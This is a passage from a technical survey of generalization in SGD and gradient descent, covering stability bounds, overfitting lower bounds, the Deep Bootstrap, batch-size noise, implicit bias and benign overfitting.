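If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more gives no information, and at step size 0.1 the bound reaches that level after five epochs. The bound depends on the step size as well as the number of steps, so in the table one epoch at 0.1 has the same bound as ten epochs at 0.01.

More data does not lower the convex bound if the step size and the number of epochs stay fixed. With five million examples, ten epochs at step size 0.01 still give a bound of 0.2, because the number of steps grows as fast as n. The bound shrinks with n only if the step size or the number of epochs falls as the sample grows. One pass with step size 1/√n, for instance, gives 2/√n, or about 0.009 for 50,000 examples.

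The proof requires that a step never increases the distance between two models when both use the same example. Rounding can violate this condition. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) shows that when a computer stores the parameters with limited precision, instability can grow with the square of the number of steps, even for smooth convex losses. Momentum has a smaller effect, since the stability bounds in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* match those for plain SGD up to a factor of 1/(1 − β)^(3/2).

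### A penalty removes the dependence on time

Adding a ridge penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss makes each step on a shared example pull the two models together, by a factor of about 1 − ηλ. The effect of the differing example now fades between one draw and the next. The expected distance stops growing where the pull, ηλδ, balances the average push, 2ηL/n. That happens at δ = 2L/(λn), so

ε ≤ 2L²/(λn)

for any number of steps. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.004 after one epoch or a thousand. (L is now the longest gradient of the penalized loss within the region to which the algorithm confines the parameters.) A faster optimizer does no harm here, much as Stark and Steinberger found for least squares with a well-chosen penalty. But a heavy penalty also keeps the gap small when it ruins the predictions.

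Hardt and colleagues explain several other common training practices in a similar way. Clipping large gradients lowers L, and averaging the models produced during training halves the bound for convex losses. They treat dropout as randomly zeroing part of each gradient, which shortens the steps. This also slows the fit to the training data, so the better bound doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

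### Neural networks and the burn-in period

A neural network's loss is not convex, so a step on the same example can move two models further apart, by a factor of up to 1 + ηM. For example, two models on either side of a hilltop move into different valleys. Over a whole run, these factors can compound to exp(Mt). With M = 1 and one epoch at step size 0.01, that is e⁵⁰⁰, which is still far too large to be useful after dividing by n. Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the step size at step k is at most c/k, so that training time grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

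They also make use of what they call a "burn-in period". The two runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example, and the chance that this happens in the first k₀ steps is at most k₀/n. By the time the models begin to separate, the steps are usually small. Choosing k₀ to balance the two risks gives, after T steps and for losses between 0 and 1, a bound of order

T^(Mc/(Mc + 1)) / n

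For M = c = L = 1, the full expression is 2√(2T)/(n − 1), which is 0.04 after ten epochs on 50,000 examples. If the number of epochs is fixed, this bound shrinks as the sample grows.

However, a run with these step sizes hardly trains after the first epoch. For c = 1, its training time is 11.4 after one epoch and 13.7 after ten, compared with 500 and 5,000 at a constant step size of 0.01. Constant steps are common in practice, but *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that the general argument cannot cover them. It constructed a smooth non-convex loss on which the instability of constant-step SGD grows exponentially with the number of steps. A useful guarantee for constant-step runs therefore has to assume more about the loss or the data.

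### What the experiments measured

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea with networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, and English text. In each case they made two training sets that differed in one example, trained a network on each with the same random seed, and recorded the distance between the two networks' parameters every 100 steps.

The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even though the theory allows exponential growth when the step size is constant. It also tended to rise and fall with the gap between training and test error. On ImageNet, the networks separated much less when the differing example came at the end of each epoch instead of the beginning, as the burn-in argument predicts. Step size also affected the ImageNet gap considerably more than model size did.

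The clearest result came from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with constant steps and no regularization. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap after a given number of epochs. This matches the proportionality in the convex bound, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. Halving the step size also halves the training time (step size times number of steps), so the network has had less opportunity to fit either signal or noise. The comparison does not show which network predicts better once both have reached the same training error.

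### From a small gap to a good model

In the example of estimating a mean, the untrained model had no generalization gap, but its predictions were by far the worst when the true mean was 10. Taking few steps helps only if the empirical risk is low when training ends. Hardt and colleagues include this condition in their main conclusion, which is that a model will generalize if SGD reaches a low training error quickly. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't show how to build a model that SGD can train this quickly.

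They also suggest preferring the model that reaches a low training error soonest. Suppose two models with convex losses and L = 1 both reach an empirical risk of 0.05 at step size 0.01, one in two epochs and the other in twenty. The upper bounds on their expected population risks are 0.09 and 0.45. This is a reason to trust the first model, but it is not evidence against the second, whose true generalization gap may be far below its bound. Ranking the two would require a lower bound on the gap for slow learners, which Hardt and colleagues list as an open question.

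Some ways of training faster do not improve the guarantee. Doubling the step size roughly halves the number of steps needed and leaves the training time unchanged. In a linear model, multiplying all the inputs by ten makes the predictions change a hundred times faster at a given step size, but it also multiplies L² by a hundred.

A bound that includes the optimization error makes the role of the step count clearer. For the average of the models along a run with constant step size η, Hardt and colleagues bound the expected excess risk by

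D²/(2t) + L²t/n + ηL²/2

where D is the distance from the starting point to the empirical risk minimizer. The first and last terms limit the optimization error and the middle one limits the gap. At a fixed training time, taking more and smaller steps lowers the bound, because only the last term changes. With D = L = 1 and 50,000 examples, the best choice for a single epoch is a training time of 129, which gives 0.0077. For ten epochs it is 154, which gives 0.0065, and with ever more steps the training time approaches 158 and the bound 0.0063. So the convex theory is an argument for limiting training time, and it slightly favors taking many steps to get there. (It does not show that extra epochs help, since an older analysis that applies only to a single pass gives 0.0045.)

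A schedule chosen for its stability can perform worse in practice. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with step sizes that shrink like 1/k and like 1/√k. The 1/√k schedule trained faster and reached higher test accuracy than the 1/k schedule, which is the one the non-convex theorem covers. Such results help explain why other researchers have defended the opposite slogan, "train longer, generalize better".

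### Whether longer runs really do worse

The upper bound on uniform stability, 2L²t/n, grows with training time and is tight up to a constant factor. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a smooth convex loss and a pair of samples for which the instability is at least a quarter of this bound when L = 1. But instability on the worst pair of samples does not imply poor predictions on average.

Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, dealt with the predictions directly. For any training time t, they constructed a smooth convex problem on which the excess risk of SGD, and of full-batch gradient descent, is at least of order

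1/t + t/n

This matches the known upper bound. The sum is smallest near t = √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples if one ignores the constants. A much longer run provably overfits on at least one problem.

In these problems, no single parameter setting minimizes the loss on every example. When one setting does, the growing term in the upper bound is t/n² instead of t/n. For runs longer than about n steps, the corresponding lower bound has no growing term, and the paper conjectures that long training does no harm in this case. The danger of a long run therefore depends on whether the examples conflict, as well as on the number of steps.

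Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, object to one-dimensional examples of overfitting in which the parameters can move any distance. In these examples, overfitting begins only after the parameters have moved a distance of order √n, where losses can be arbitrarily large. They consider this a flaw in the problem rather than in gradient descent, and in their own work they confine the parameters to a ball of radius 1.

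### Full-batch gradient descent in the same number of steps

Losses with corners, such as the hinge loss used in some classifiers, are harder to analyze because a step on the same example can move two models further apart even when the loss is convex. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proved that this adds an unavoidable term of order η√T to the instability of full-batch gradient descent after T steps. One-pass SGD has the same extra term, which equals 1 with the usual step size of 1/√n and T = n, so the stability bound is useless. An unstable algorithm can still generalize well, however. One-pass SGD has a guaranteed excess risk of order 1/√n because every step uses a fresh example.

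Full-batch gradient descent has no such protection. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn’t Help)*, proved that it can overfit badly in the same number of steps in which SGD succeeds. In their construction, each example assigns a random zero or one to every coordinate, and its loss penalizes movement along the coordinates assigned a one. With n training examples and far more than 2ⁿ coordinates, some coordinates are zero in every training example. Moving along one of these adds no penalty on the training set, but half of all new examples penalize it.

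A very small extra term in the loss, averaged over the sample, identifies the coordinates that the whole sample leaves unpenalized. Another term, which has a sharp corner, then makes gradient descent move along a different one of these coordinates at each step. After T perpendicular steps of size η, the model is η√T from its starting point, and its excess risk is of that order. SGD uses one example at a time, and no single example is enough to identify these coordinates.

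SGD reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n after n steps, and full-batch gradient descent needs on the order of n² steps to match it. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps for SGD and 100 million for full-batch gradient descent.

| Method | Step size | Steps | Training time | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Full-batch | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
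| Full-batch | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The two runs with 10,000 steps have very different guarantees, so the number of steps alone does not determine the guarantee. Neither does training time, which is the same in all three rows. Here the full-batch method avoids overfitting by taking ten thousand times as many steps, each of which processes the whole sample. Even with a ridge penalty, it still needs about n² steps, at least with a standard step-size schedule. With the penalty, though, the steps are needed to avoid undertraining, because the optimizer has to bring the penalized empirical risk within about 1/n of its minimum to guarantee an excess risk of 1/√n.

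A problem with more than 2ⁿ parameters is unrealistic, but later constructions need far fewer. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) reduced the number to the order of n². *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) then showed that the requirement of about n² steps applies once there are more parameters than examples, which is common in modern networks.

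The losses in these constructions are still unusual. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, proved that the difference in step counts disappears, up to logarithms, for generalized linear models such as logistic regression, where the loss depends on the parameters only through a linear prediction. For these models, early-stopped gradient descent needs only about n steps and no explicit regularization penalty. This is consistent with the linear problem on which Wu and colleagues found one-pass SGD far ahead, because the true coefficient in that problem grows with n and the guarantee weakens as the coefficients grow. The separation therefore proves that a step count is not enough in general, but it gives no reason to expect full-batch training to fail on ordinary regression problems.

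Burla and Livni studied much longer full-batch training. They constructed a convex problem with 6n parameters and a unique empirical risk minimizer that predicts badly. Every model whose empirical risk is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum also predicts badly, so any optimizer that gets that close will overfit. For gradient descent, they proved a worst-case excess risk of at least order √(t/n^(3/2)) for training times t above √n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, severe overfitting is certain on some problem by a training time of 1,000,000 and is possible under the best upper bound at 10,000. What happens between those times is unknown, and the result has not yet been extended to smooth losses.

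### Stability on typical samples

Uniform stability is defined by the worst possible sample, which may almost never occur. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) gives an example with one parameter and two equally common types of example, A and B. On type B the loss has a single minimum at 1. On type A it also has a shallower minimum at 3. If every training example is of type A, a run that starts near 3 stays there. Replacing one of them with a type B example eventually moves the model to 1. A single example can therefore change the outcome completely, however large the sample, so the uniform stability bound never falls below a constant. But a random sample of 50 examples consists entirely of type A less than once in 10¹⁵ draws, and with almost any other sample a long run ends at 1.

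Researchers have responded by averaging over samples from the actual data distribution. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) traces this change to work from 2010 and to Kuzborskij and Lampert, who in 2018 gave bounds for SGD that hold for a given data distribution. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains such a result for linear models with a ridge penalty that can be as small as order 1/n⁴. If the inputs vary enough in every direction they span, the average instability is of order 1/n and does not grow with the number of steps. Variation in the data pulls the two models together, as a larger penalty would. But the theorem limits the step size to a multiple of the penalty, so a penalty of order 1/n⁴ requires steps far too small for practical training.

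Ma and colleagues proved a bound for neural networks that allows steps of order 1/√k if the network is homogeneous. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have this property. The class a homogeneous network predicts depends only on the direction of its weight vector. In the case they study most closely, a step changes this direction in proportion to the step size times the length of the weight vector. Because the weights shrink during training, steps of order 1/√k can change the direction as little as steps of order 1/k would.

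The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never falls below half the lowest achievable population risk, with loss and risk both measured after rescaling the weights to length 1. A network that fits every mislabelled example violates the second assumption, because its training loss is zero. Its population risk stays above zero, so the gap between the two is large no matter how few steps the optimizer took.

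## The case that learning fast from fresh data is generalizing well

Stability arguments are meant to show that training on the same examples many times does not make a model depend on them too heavily. If the algorithm uses each example only once, this problem does not arise, and faster progress in training is faster progress on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that much of this reasoning still applies when a network trains on the same images a hundred times.

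### Why a single pass lowers the population risk

Let w be the current parameters and z a fresh example. Since w does not depend on z, averaging the gradient over all possible z gives

E[∇ℓ(w; z)] = ∇R(w)

The gradient on a fresh example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this also holds for batches. Averaging over b fresh examples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides its variance by b. One-pass SGD thus takes noisy gradient steps on the population risk.

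An example drawn again from a fixed sample has expected gradient ∇R̂(w) instead. In mean estimation, a fresh value moves w, on average, toward the true mean, while a reused value moves it toward the sample mean. If the step size for the k-th fresh value is 1/k, w is always the average of the values so far. If the values have variance 4, the expected excess risk is then 2/k. It is 0.5 after four values, the same as for the converged model in the earlier example, and 0.02 after a hundred.

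*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) makes a similar comparison for networks made only of matrix multiplications. The equations for full-batch training on a fixed sample contain a term that builds up the gap between test and training loss. That term disappears in one-pass training, where gradient noise only adds variance.

*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that a step size of order 1/√n, which gives SGD the best possible worst-case guarantee after one pass, can lead to a large population risk after a second.

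### When computing time is the limit

Fresh examples help only if there is time to process them. Bottou and Bousquet compare the trained model with R*, the lowest risk that any predictor could reach, and split the difference into three parts:

R(w) − R* = [R(w°) − R*] + [R(ŵ) − R(w°)] + [R(w) − R(ŵ)]

The *approximation error*, R(w°) − R*, comes from the limits of the model class. The *estimation error*, R(ŵ) − R(w°), comes from the finite sample. The last part is the *optimization error*. A larger model class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process.

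When computing time is limited, gradient descent can also reach a lower total error by optimizing less precisely on more examples. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 coefficients and, with n examples, an estimation error of about 1,000/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Starting from an optimization error of 1, gradient descent needs twice as many steps to reach 0.000001 as to reach 0.001. With 100,000 examples and the higher precision, the two errors add up to about 0.010. In the same computing time, gradient descent can train on 200,000 examples at the lower precision, and the sum falls to about 0.006.

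SGD's running time depends heavily on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the empirical risk. (In linear regression, this is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance.) The bound on the number of steps grows like κ² for SGD and like κ for gradient descent. Preconditioning SGD with the inverse of the curvature matrix removes κ from the bound, but each step then takes about d times as long, where d is the number of parameters. With κ = 100 and d = 1,000, preconditioning reduces the number of steps by a factor of 10,000 and makes each step take 1,000 times as long, so the run is ten times faster. The faster optimizer leads to better predictions here because the user can process more examples in the time available.

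### Kernel methods that run out of time

Ma and Belkin (2017), in *Diving into the shallows*, showed that limited computation can severely restrict what kernel regression fits. With a smooth kernel, such as the Gaussian, the variances of successive directions fall almost exponentially. Since gradient descent fits a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of a direction with variance s, each further direction takes many times longer than the last. The number of directions it can fit in t steps therefore grows only about as fast as log t, or a small power of log t, even with unlimited data.

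Ma and Belkin's example is a square wave, which equals 1 on half of a circle and −1 on the other half, like the labels in a simple two-class problem. It is a sum of sine waves with odd numbers of cycles around the circle. With the kernel they used, a wave with j cycles has variance exp(−j²/2). At a step size of 1, gradient descent fits 67% of the three-cycle wave in 100 steps and 98% of the five-cycle wave in a million. Fitting 63% of the seven-cycle wave would take over 40 billion steps. They found that going from 100 steps to a million barely improved the approximation.

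They saw the same slow progress on real data. For 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, gradient descent gave these results.

| Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0961 | 0.0974 | 7.60% |
| 1,280 | 0.0260 | 0.0459 | 3.26% |
| 10,240 | 0.0024 | 0.0364 | 2.39% |
| 81,920 | 0.00002 | 0.0355 | 2.49% |

The stopping rule of Yao and colleagues gives about 10 steps for a sample of this size when r = 1. Ma and Belkin attribute the discrepancy to the rule's assumption that, with a smooth kernel, the target function is extremely smooth. Class labels usually change abruptly at the boundary between classes. Stopping before convergence can still help. On another dataset, HINT-M, test loss rose from 0.0314 to 0.0342 between the last two step counts. But with a million examples, even 10,000 steps take too long, so training ends when time runs out. Ma and Belkin call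 this regularization "by impatience", and the model usually underfits.

EigenPro is a preconditioner that estimates the 160 directions of largest variance from a subsample of 4,800 examples and shrinks the gradient along them. This allows a larger step size, which speeds up learning in all the lower-variance directions without changing the empirical risk minimizer. On four datasets, EigenPro matched the accuracy of an exactly computed kernel classifier in 6 to 35 times fewer epochs than standard SGD, though each epoch took about 20% longer.

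After ten epochs on about a million speech examples, EigenPro had an error of 31.7%, compared with 33.0% for standard SGD. EigenPro took longer, though, at 3.2 hours to SGD's 2.2. The result supports the value of speed when computing is limited, but it does not test the argument from fresh examples because both runs reused their data.

### The Deep Bootstrap

Nakkiran and colleagues extended that argument to repeated data by comparing two training runs. In the "real" world, a network trains on n examples for many epochs. In the "ideal" world, the same network trains with the same step sizes, batch size and number of steps, but every batch contains fresh examples. After t steps,

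real test error = ideal test error + (real test error − ideal test error)

They call the difference in parentheses the *bootstrap error*, after a statistical method that draws repeatedly from a sample in place of the population. Neither part involves the training error, so the split is still informative when a network fits its training data perfectly. If the bootstrap error is small, a network's test error depends mainly on how fast it learns from an unlimited supply of data.

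The comparison needs an end point because the ideal network can keep improving after the real one has fitted its sample and almost stopped changing. The researchers stop both runs when the real network's training error falls to 1%, or after the planned number of epochs.

They compare *soft error*, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Two networks can have the same soft error but different ordinary error, which matters to a user who only wants the most likely label. Suppose 80% of a certain kind of image are labeled "cat" and 20% are labeled "dog". With unlimited data, a network would learn these probabilities and always answer "cat", so it would be wrong 20% of the time. A network that fits every label in a finite sample tends to answer "cat" for only 80% of such images, so it is wrong 32% of the time. Both networks have a soft error of 32%. In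 their experiments, the gap in ordinary error was often small too, but less consistently.

### Fifty thousand images against five million

CIFAR-10 has too few images for ideal-world training, so Nakkiran and colleagues built CIFAR-5m, a set of six million similar images produced by a generative model and labeled by a classifier with 98.5% accuracy. The real-world networks trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, and the ideal-world networks trained on 5 million for one epoch.

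A convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer each had similar test soft errors in the two worlds throughout training, despite large gaps between training and test error in the real world. The researchers then trained 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and each network's final soft errors in the two worlds were often within 3% of each other. This is close agreement for such varied networks, but a 3% difference could reverse the ranking of two similar networks.

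Another experiment trained networks to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. The real-world networks trained on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs, while the networks standing in for the ideal world trained on 155,000 for fewer than eight epochs. Random cropping and flipping made each repetition different. The results were again close, but this test is weaker because the "ideal" networks also reused photographs.

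Another experiment compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent all the same functions. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network predicted much better. Researchers usually attribute such differences to implicit regularization, which leads the optimizer to a better solution among the many that fit the sample. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same advantage in the ideal world, where the convolutional network learned faster from fresh images. The remaining question is why convolutional networks learn faster there.

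If the two worlds agree, the real network's final test error is roughly what the ideal network has reached by the time the real one converges. A network then generalizes better if it learns quickly from fresh data and fits the training set slowly. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, can help by slowing the fit. For ResNet-18, random crops and flips hardly affected learning in the ideal world but delayed convergence in the real one, so the real network had longer to improve. For AlexNet and a fully connected network, however, the same alterations significantly slowed learning from fresh images. A larger sample also helps mainly because it takes longer to fit.

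An optimizer that doubled the speed of both learning from fresh data and fitting the sample would therefore halve the number of steps and leave the final test error about the same. To improve predictions, it has to speed up the first more than the second. This conflicts with a simple reading of "train faster, generalize better", since augmentation improves predictions while making the training error fall more slowly.

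### Where the two worlds separate

Nakkiran and colleagues found larger bootstrap errors with small samples and without data augmentation. They also warn of large differences when the real network's test error does not fall steadily, such as when it rises and then falls again.

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" gives a counterexample in linear regression. It compares a real model, which reuses a fixed training set, with an ideal model, which sees fresh data at every step. The inputs had 1,000 features, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1, and the label was equal to the first feature. With 20 training examples, the ideal model did far better than the real one. When the label was changed to the sign of the first feature and the training set had 100 examples, the two models stayed close even as the gap between the real model's training and test error grew. Even the best linear model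 predicts the sign with a mean squared error of 0.36, so unlimited data helps less. But the sample size also changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the new label.

Even where the soft errors agree, the test losses can differ drastically. As the real network fits its sample more closely, its weights keep growing and its predicted probabilities approach zero or one, so it incurs a very large loss whenever it is confident and wrong. Because the ideal network keeps training on new examples, its probabilities stay more moderate. The agreement between the worlds therefore covers the predicted labels but not the population risk for the loss that the optimizer minimizes.

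### Gradient noise in a single pass

When networks train on the same data repeatedly, small batches often lead to better predictions than large ones. A common explanation is that the noisier gradients of small batches steer SGD toward better solutions. If noise also had this effect in a single pass through the data, an optimizer that reduced noise to make faster progress could produce a worse model.

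Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found no benefit from small batches when the model sees each example only once. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m and a small GPT-2 language model on web text, using different batch sizes. With repeated data, large batches led at first but then got stuck at a higher test loss than small ones. In a single pass, large batches stayed ahead at every step count.

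They proposed that one-pass SGD follows a "golden path", which gradient descent would take without noise, and that noise only causes fluctuations around this path and slows progress. To test this, they trained the language model with a batch size of 64 for 60% of the run and then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start. In similar experiments, they compared the predicted probabilities of the switched model with those of a low-noise model at the same loss. These predictions differed no more than those of two separately trained low-noise models.

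These comparisons used equal numbers of steps, so the runs with batches of 512 used eight times as much data as those with batches of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples instead, larger batches did worse. Their finding that noise has no regularizing benefit in a single pass does not imply that large batches make better use of data.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens at each batch size from 1 to 4,096, tuning the settings separately for each. All four optimizers they tried reached their lowest validation loss with the smallest batches. With a larger GPT-2 model, batch sizes of 1 and 512 reached about the same loss. They suggest that language models stop training far from a minimum, where the gradient is large compared with its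 noise, so many rough steps are more efficient than a few precise ones. If so, small batches help by speeding up optimization, which is compatible with the golden path.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that growing the batch size during training gives a lower validation loss than small or large fixed batches for the same number of tokens. The paper's explanation is that gradient noise grows as the parameters move away from their starting point, so small batches are enough early on and larger ones become useful later.

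Corlouer and colleagues mathematically analyzed gradient noise in deep linear networks. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the components of its target one after another, from the largest to the smallest. With fresh data, gradient noise usually slowed the learning of each component but did not change their order. SGD ended at the same solution as training without gradient noise when the labels were noise-free, and kept fluctuating around a point close to that solution when they were noisy. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments showed the same pattern when these conditions did not hold exactly.

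*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) gives an example in which noise helps when the training set is fixed. By chance, the sample produces a misleading minimum in the empirical risk that is deeper and broader than the one that predicts well. SGD settles at the better minimum and has a lower average test loss than full-batch gradient descent, with or without artificial noise. This result does not contradict the findings for one-pass training, where examples are always fresh and no fixed sample can create such a minimum.

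Language models with the same loss can differ in accuracy on later tasks, according to earlier work cited in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The earlier work attributed the difference to the optimizer's tendency to reach flat minima, around which the loss changes little. The 2026 paper found that flatness in fine-tuned models varied with batch size and learning rate as predicted, but did not reliably rank models with the same loss.

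Regularization can still help when a model trains on each example only once. Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero at each step, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m. Weight decay may limit how much the noise in individual fresh examples affects the parameters, or it may make optimization easier. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

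## The case for training to convergence

A network trained for many epochs on a fixed sample can usually fit it in infinitely many ways, some of which predict well and some badly. The argument for training to convergence is that gradient descent tends to end at one of the good solutions, so the last part of a run is harmless or even useful. This tendency is called implicit regularization, and mathematicians know exactly which solution gradient descent approaches in two linear problems.

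### The smallest solution that fits

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the paper behind the random-label experiment described earlier, give a short derivation for least squares with more parameters than examples. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the list of labels. The gradient on one example is the prediction error times the input, so every step adds a multiple of some training input to w. A run that starts at zero therefore always has the form w = Xᵀα, where α is a list of n numbers. If the run converges to a model that fits every label, then Xw = y as well, and together these give

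XXᵀα = y

When no training input is a combination of the others, this equation has exactly one solution, so the end point does not depend on the step size or the order of the examples.

The vector w is also the shortest one that fits the data exactly. Any other vector v that does so differs from w by a vector u with Xu = 0. Since u is perpendicular to every training input, it is also perpendicular to w, so ‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u‖².

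Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and label 5. Every w with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it, including (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). Gradient descent started from zero moves along (2, 1) and stops at w = (2, 1), which has length 2.24. A run that starts at (0, 5) already fits the label and never moves. In general, gradient descent converges to the interpolating model nearest to its starting point.

The spectral filter leads to the same conclusion. Along a direction in which the sample does not vary, s = 0, so the fitted fraction 1 − exp(−st) stays at zero however long training runs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that momentum and random sampling of examples do not change the end point in this problem.

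Zhang and colleagues tested such solutions by solving the equation exactly for kernel models. On MNIST digits, the interpolating model had a test error of 1.2%, which fell to 0.6% when they first applied a wavelet transform to the images. Adding a penalty improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, with features from a random convolutional network, the error was 17%, and a ridge penalty lowered it to 15%. The wavelet transform halved the error on MNIST but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so the norm is a poor predictor of test error when the features differ.

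### When fitting the noise does little harm

The smallest interpolating model fits the label noise along with the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it still predicts almost as well as the best linear model. Their answer depends on how the variances of the inputs, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, fall off. For the directions after the k-th, they define two effective ranks:

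rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …) / sₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)² / (sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Up to constants, fitting the noise then adds

σ² · (k*/n + n/R)

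to the excess risk, where R is the second effective rank of the weak directions. Overfitting is benign if there are few strong directions compared with n, and far more than n weak ones with fairly similar variances. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the model will lose too much of the signal.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. Ignoring constants, the noise adds (10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000)σ² = 0.011σ² to the test error. Ordinary least squares on the ten high-variance directions alone would add about 0.01σ², so fitting every label exactly adds only about 0.001σ² more.

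The noise adds so little error because the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each weak part has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two different ones is about 0.01 in size. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adjusting its weak coefficients in a way that hardly changes its predictions for other inputs. On a new input, each adjustment contributes about 0.01/10 = 0.001 of the noise it fits. Over 1,000 examples, this adds up to a squared error of 1,000 × 0.001² × σ², or 0.001σ².

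The weak directions act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty of 10/1,000 = 0.01, which shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1%. The total variance of the weak directions has to stay small because, if it were 10,000 instead of 10, those coefficients would shrink by about 91%. If only 2,000 weak directions made up the total of 10, the patterns would overlap much more, and the noise would add about half of σ² or more to the error.

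These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues showed that no power law i^(−a) satisfies them for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions. On the power laws with a above 1 that Wu and colleagues studied, the minimum-norm model keeps an excess risk proportional to the noise variance however large the sample, whereas stopped gradient descent improves steadily as the sample grows. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n, and the inputs vary slightly at random in all of them.

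The results can differ for norms other than the ordinary length of a vector. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, benign overfitting can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

Benign overfitting also exposes a limit of the stability argument, because a model that overfits benignly can be unstable and still predict well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one example can change the model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average prediction error. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), this does not contradict classical learning theory, because the theory's guarantees assume a simple model class or an algorithm that gives up some fit for simplicity,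 and neither holds here.

### Separable classes and the widest margin

Classification works differently because the usual loss has no minimizer. Suppose the labels y are +1 or −1 and a linear model predicts the sign of w·x. The data are separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Lengthening such a w always lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), so the empirical risk approaches zero only as w grows without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, and Soudry and colleagues found the direction that gradient descent approaches.

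For almost every separable dataset, they proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that stays bounded

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example. This is the maximum-margin solution, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A support vector machine computes it deliberately, whereas gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches it without any penalty or margin in the objective. Unlike the end point in least squares, the limit does not depend on the starting point. It does depend on the optimizer, and Adam went to a different direction in one of their experiments.

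The loss's exponential tail explains both the direction of w and the log t growth of its length. An example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−y w·x). If y w·x is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first contributes about 150 times as much, and this ratio rises to about 22,000 once w has doubled in length. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w grows along a combination of them, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution. The steps shrink exponentially as w gets longer, so its length grows only like log t.

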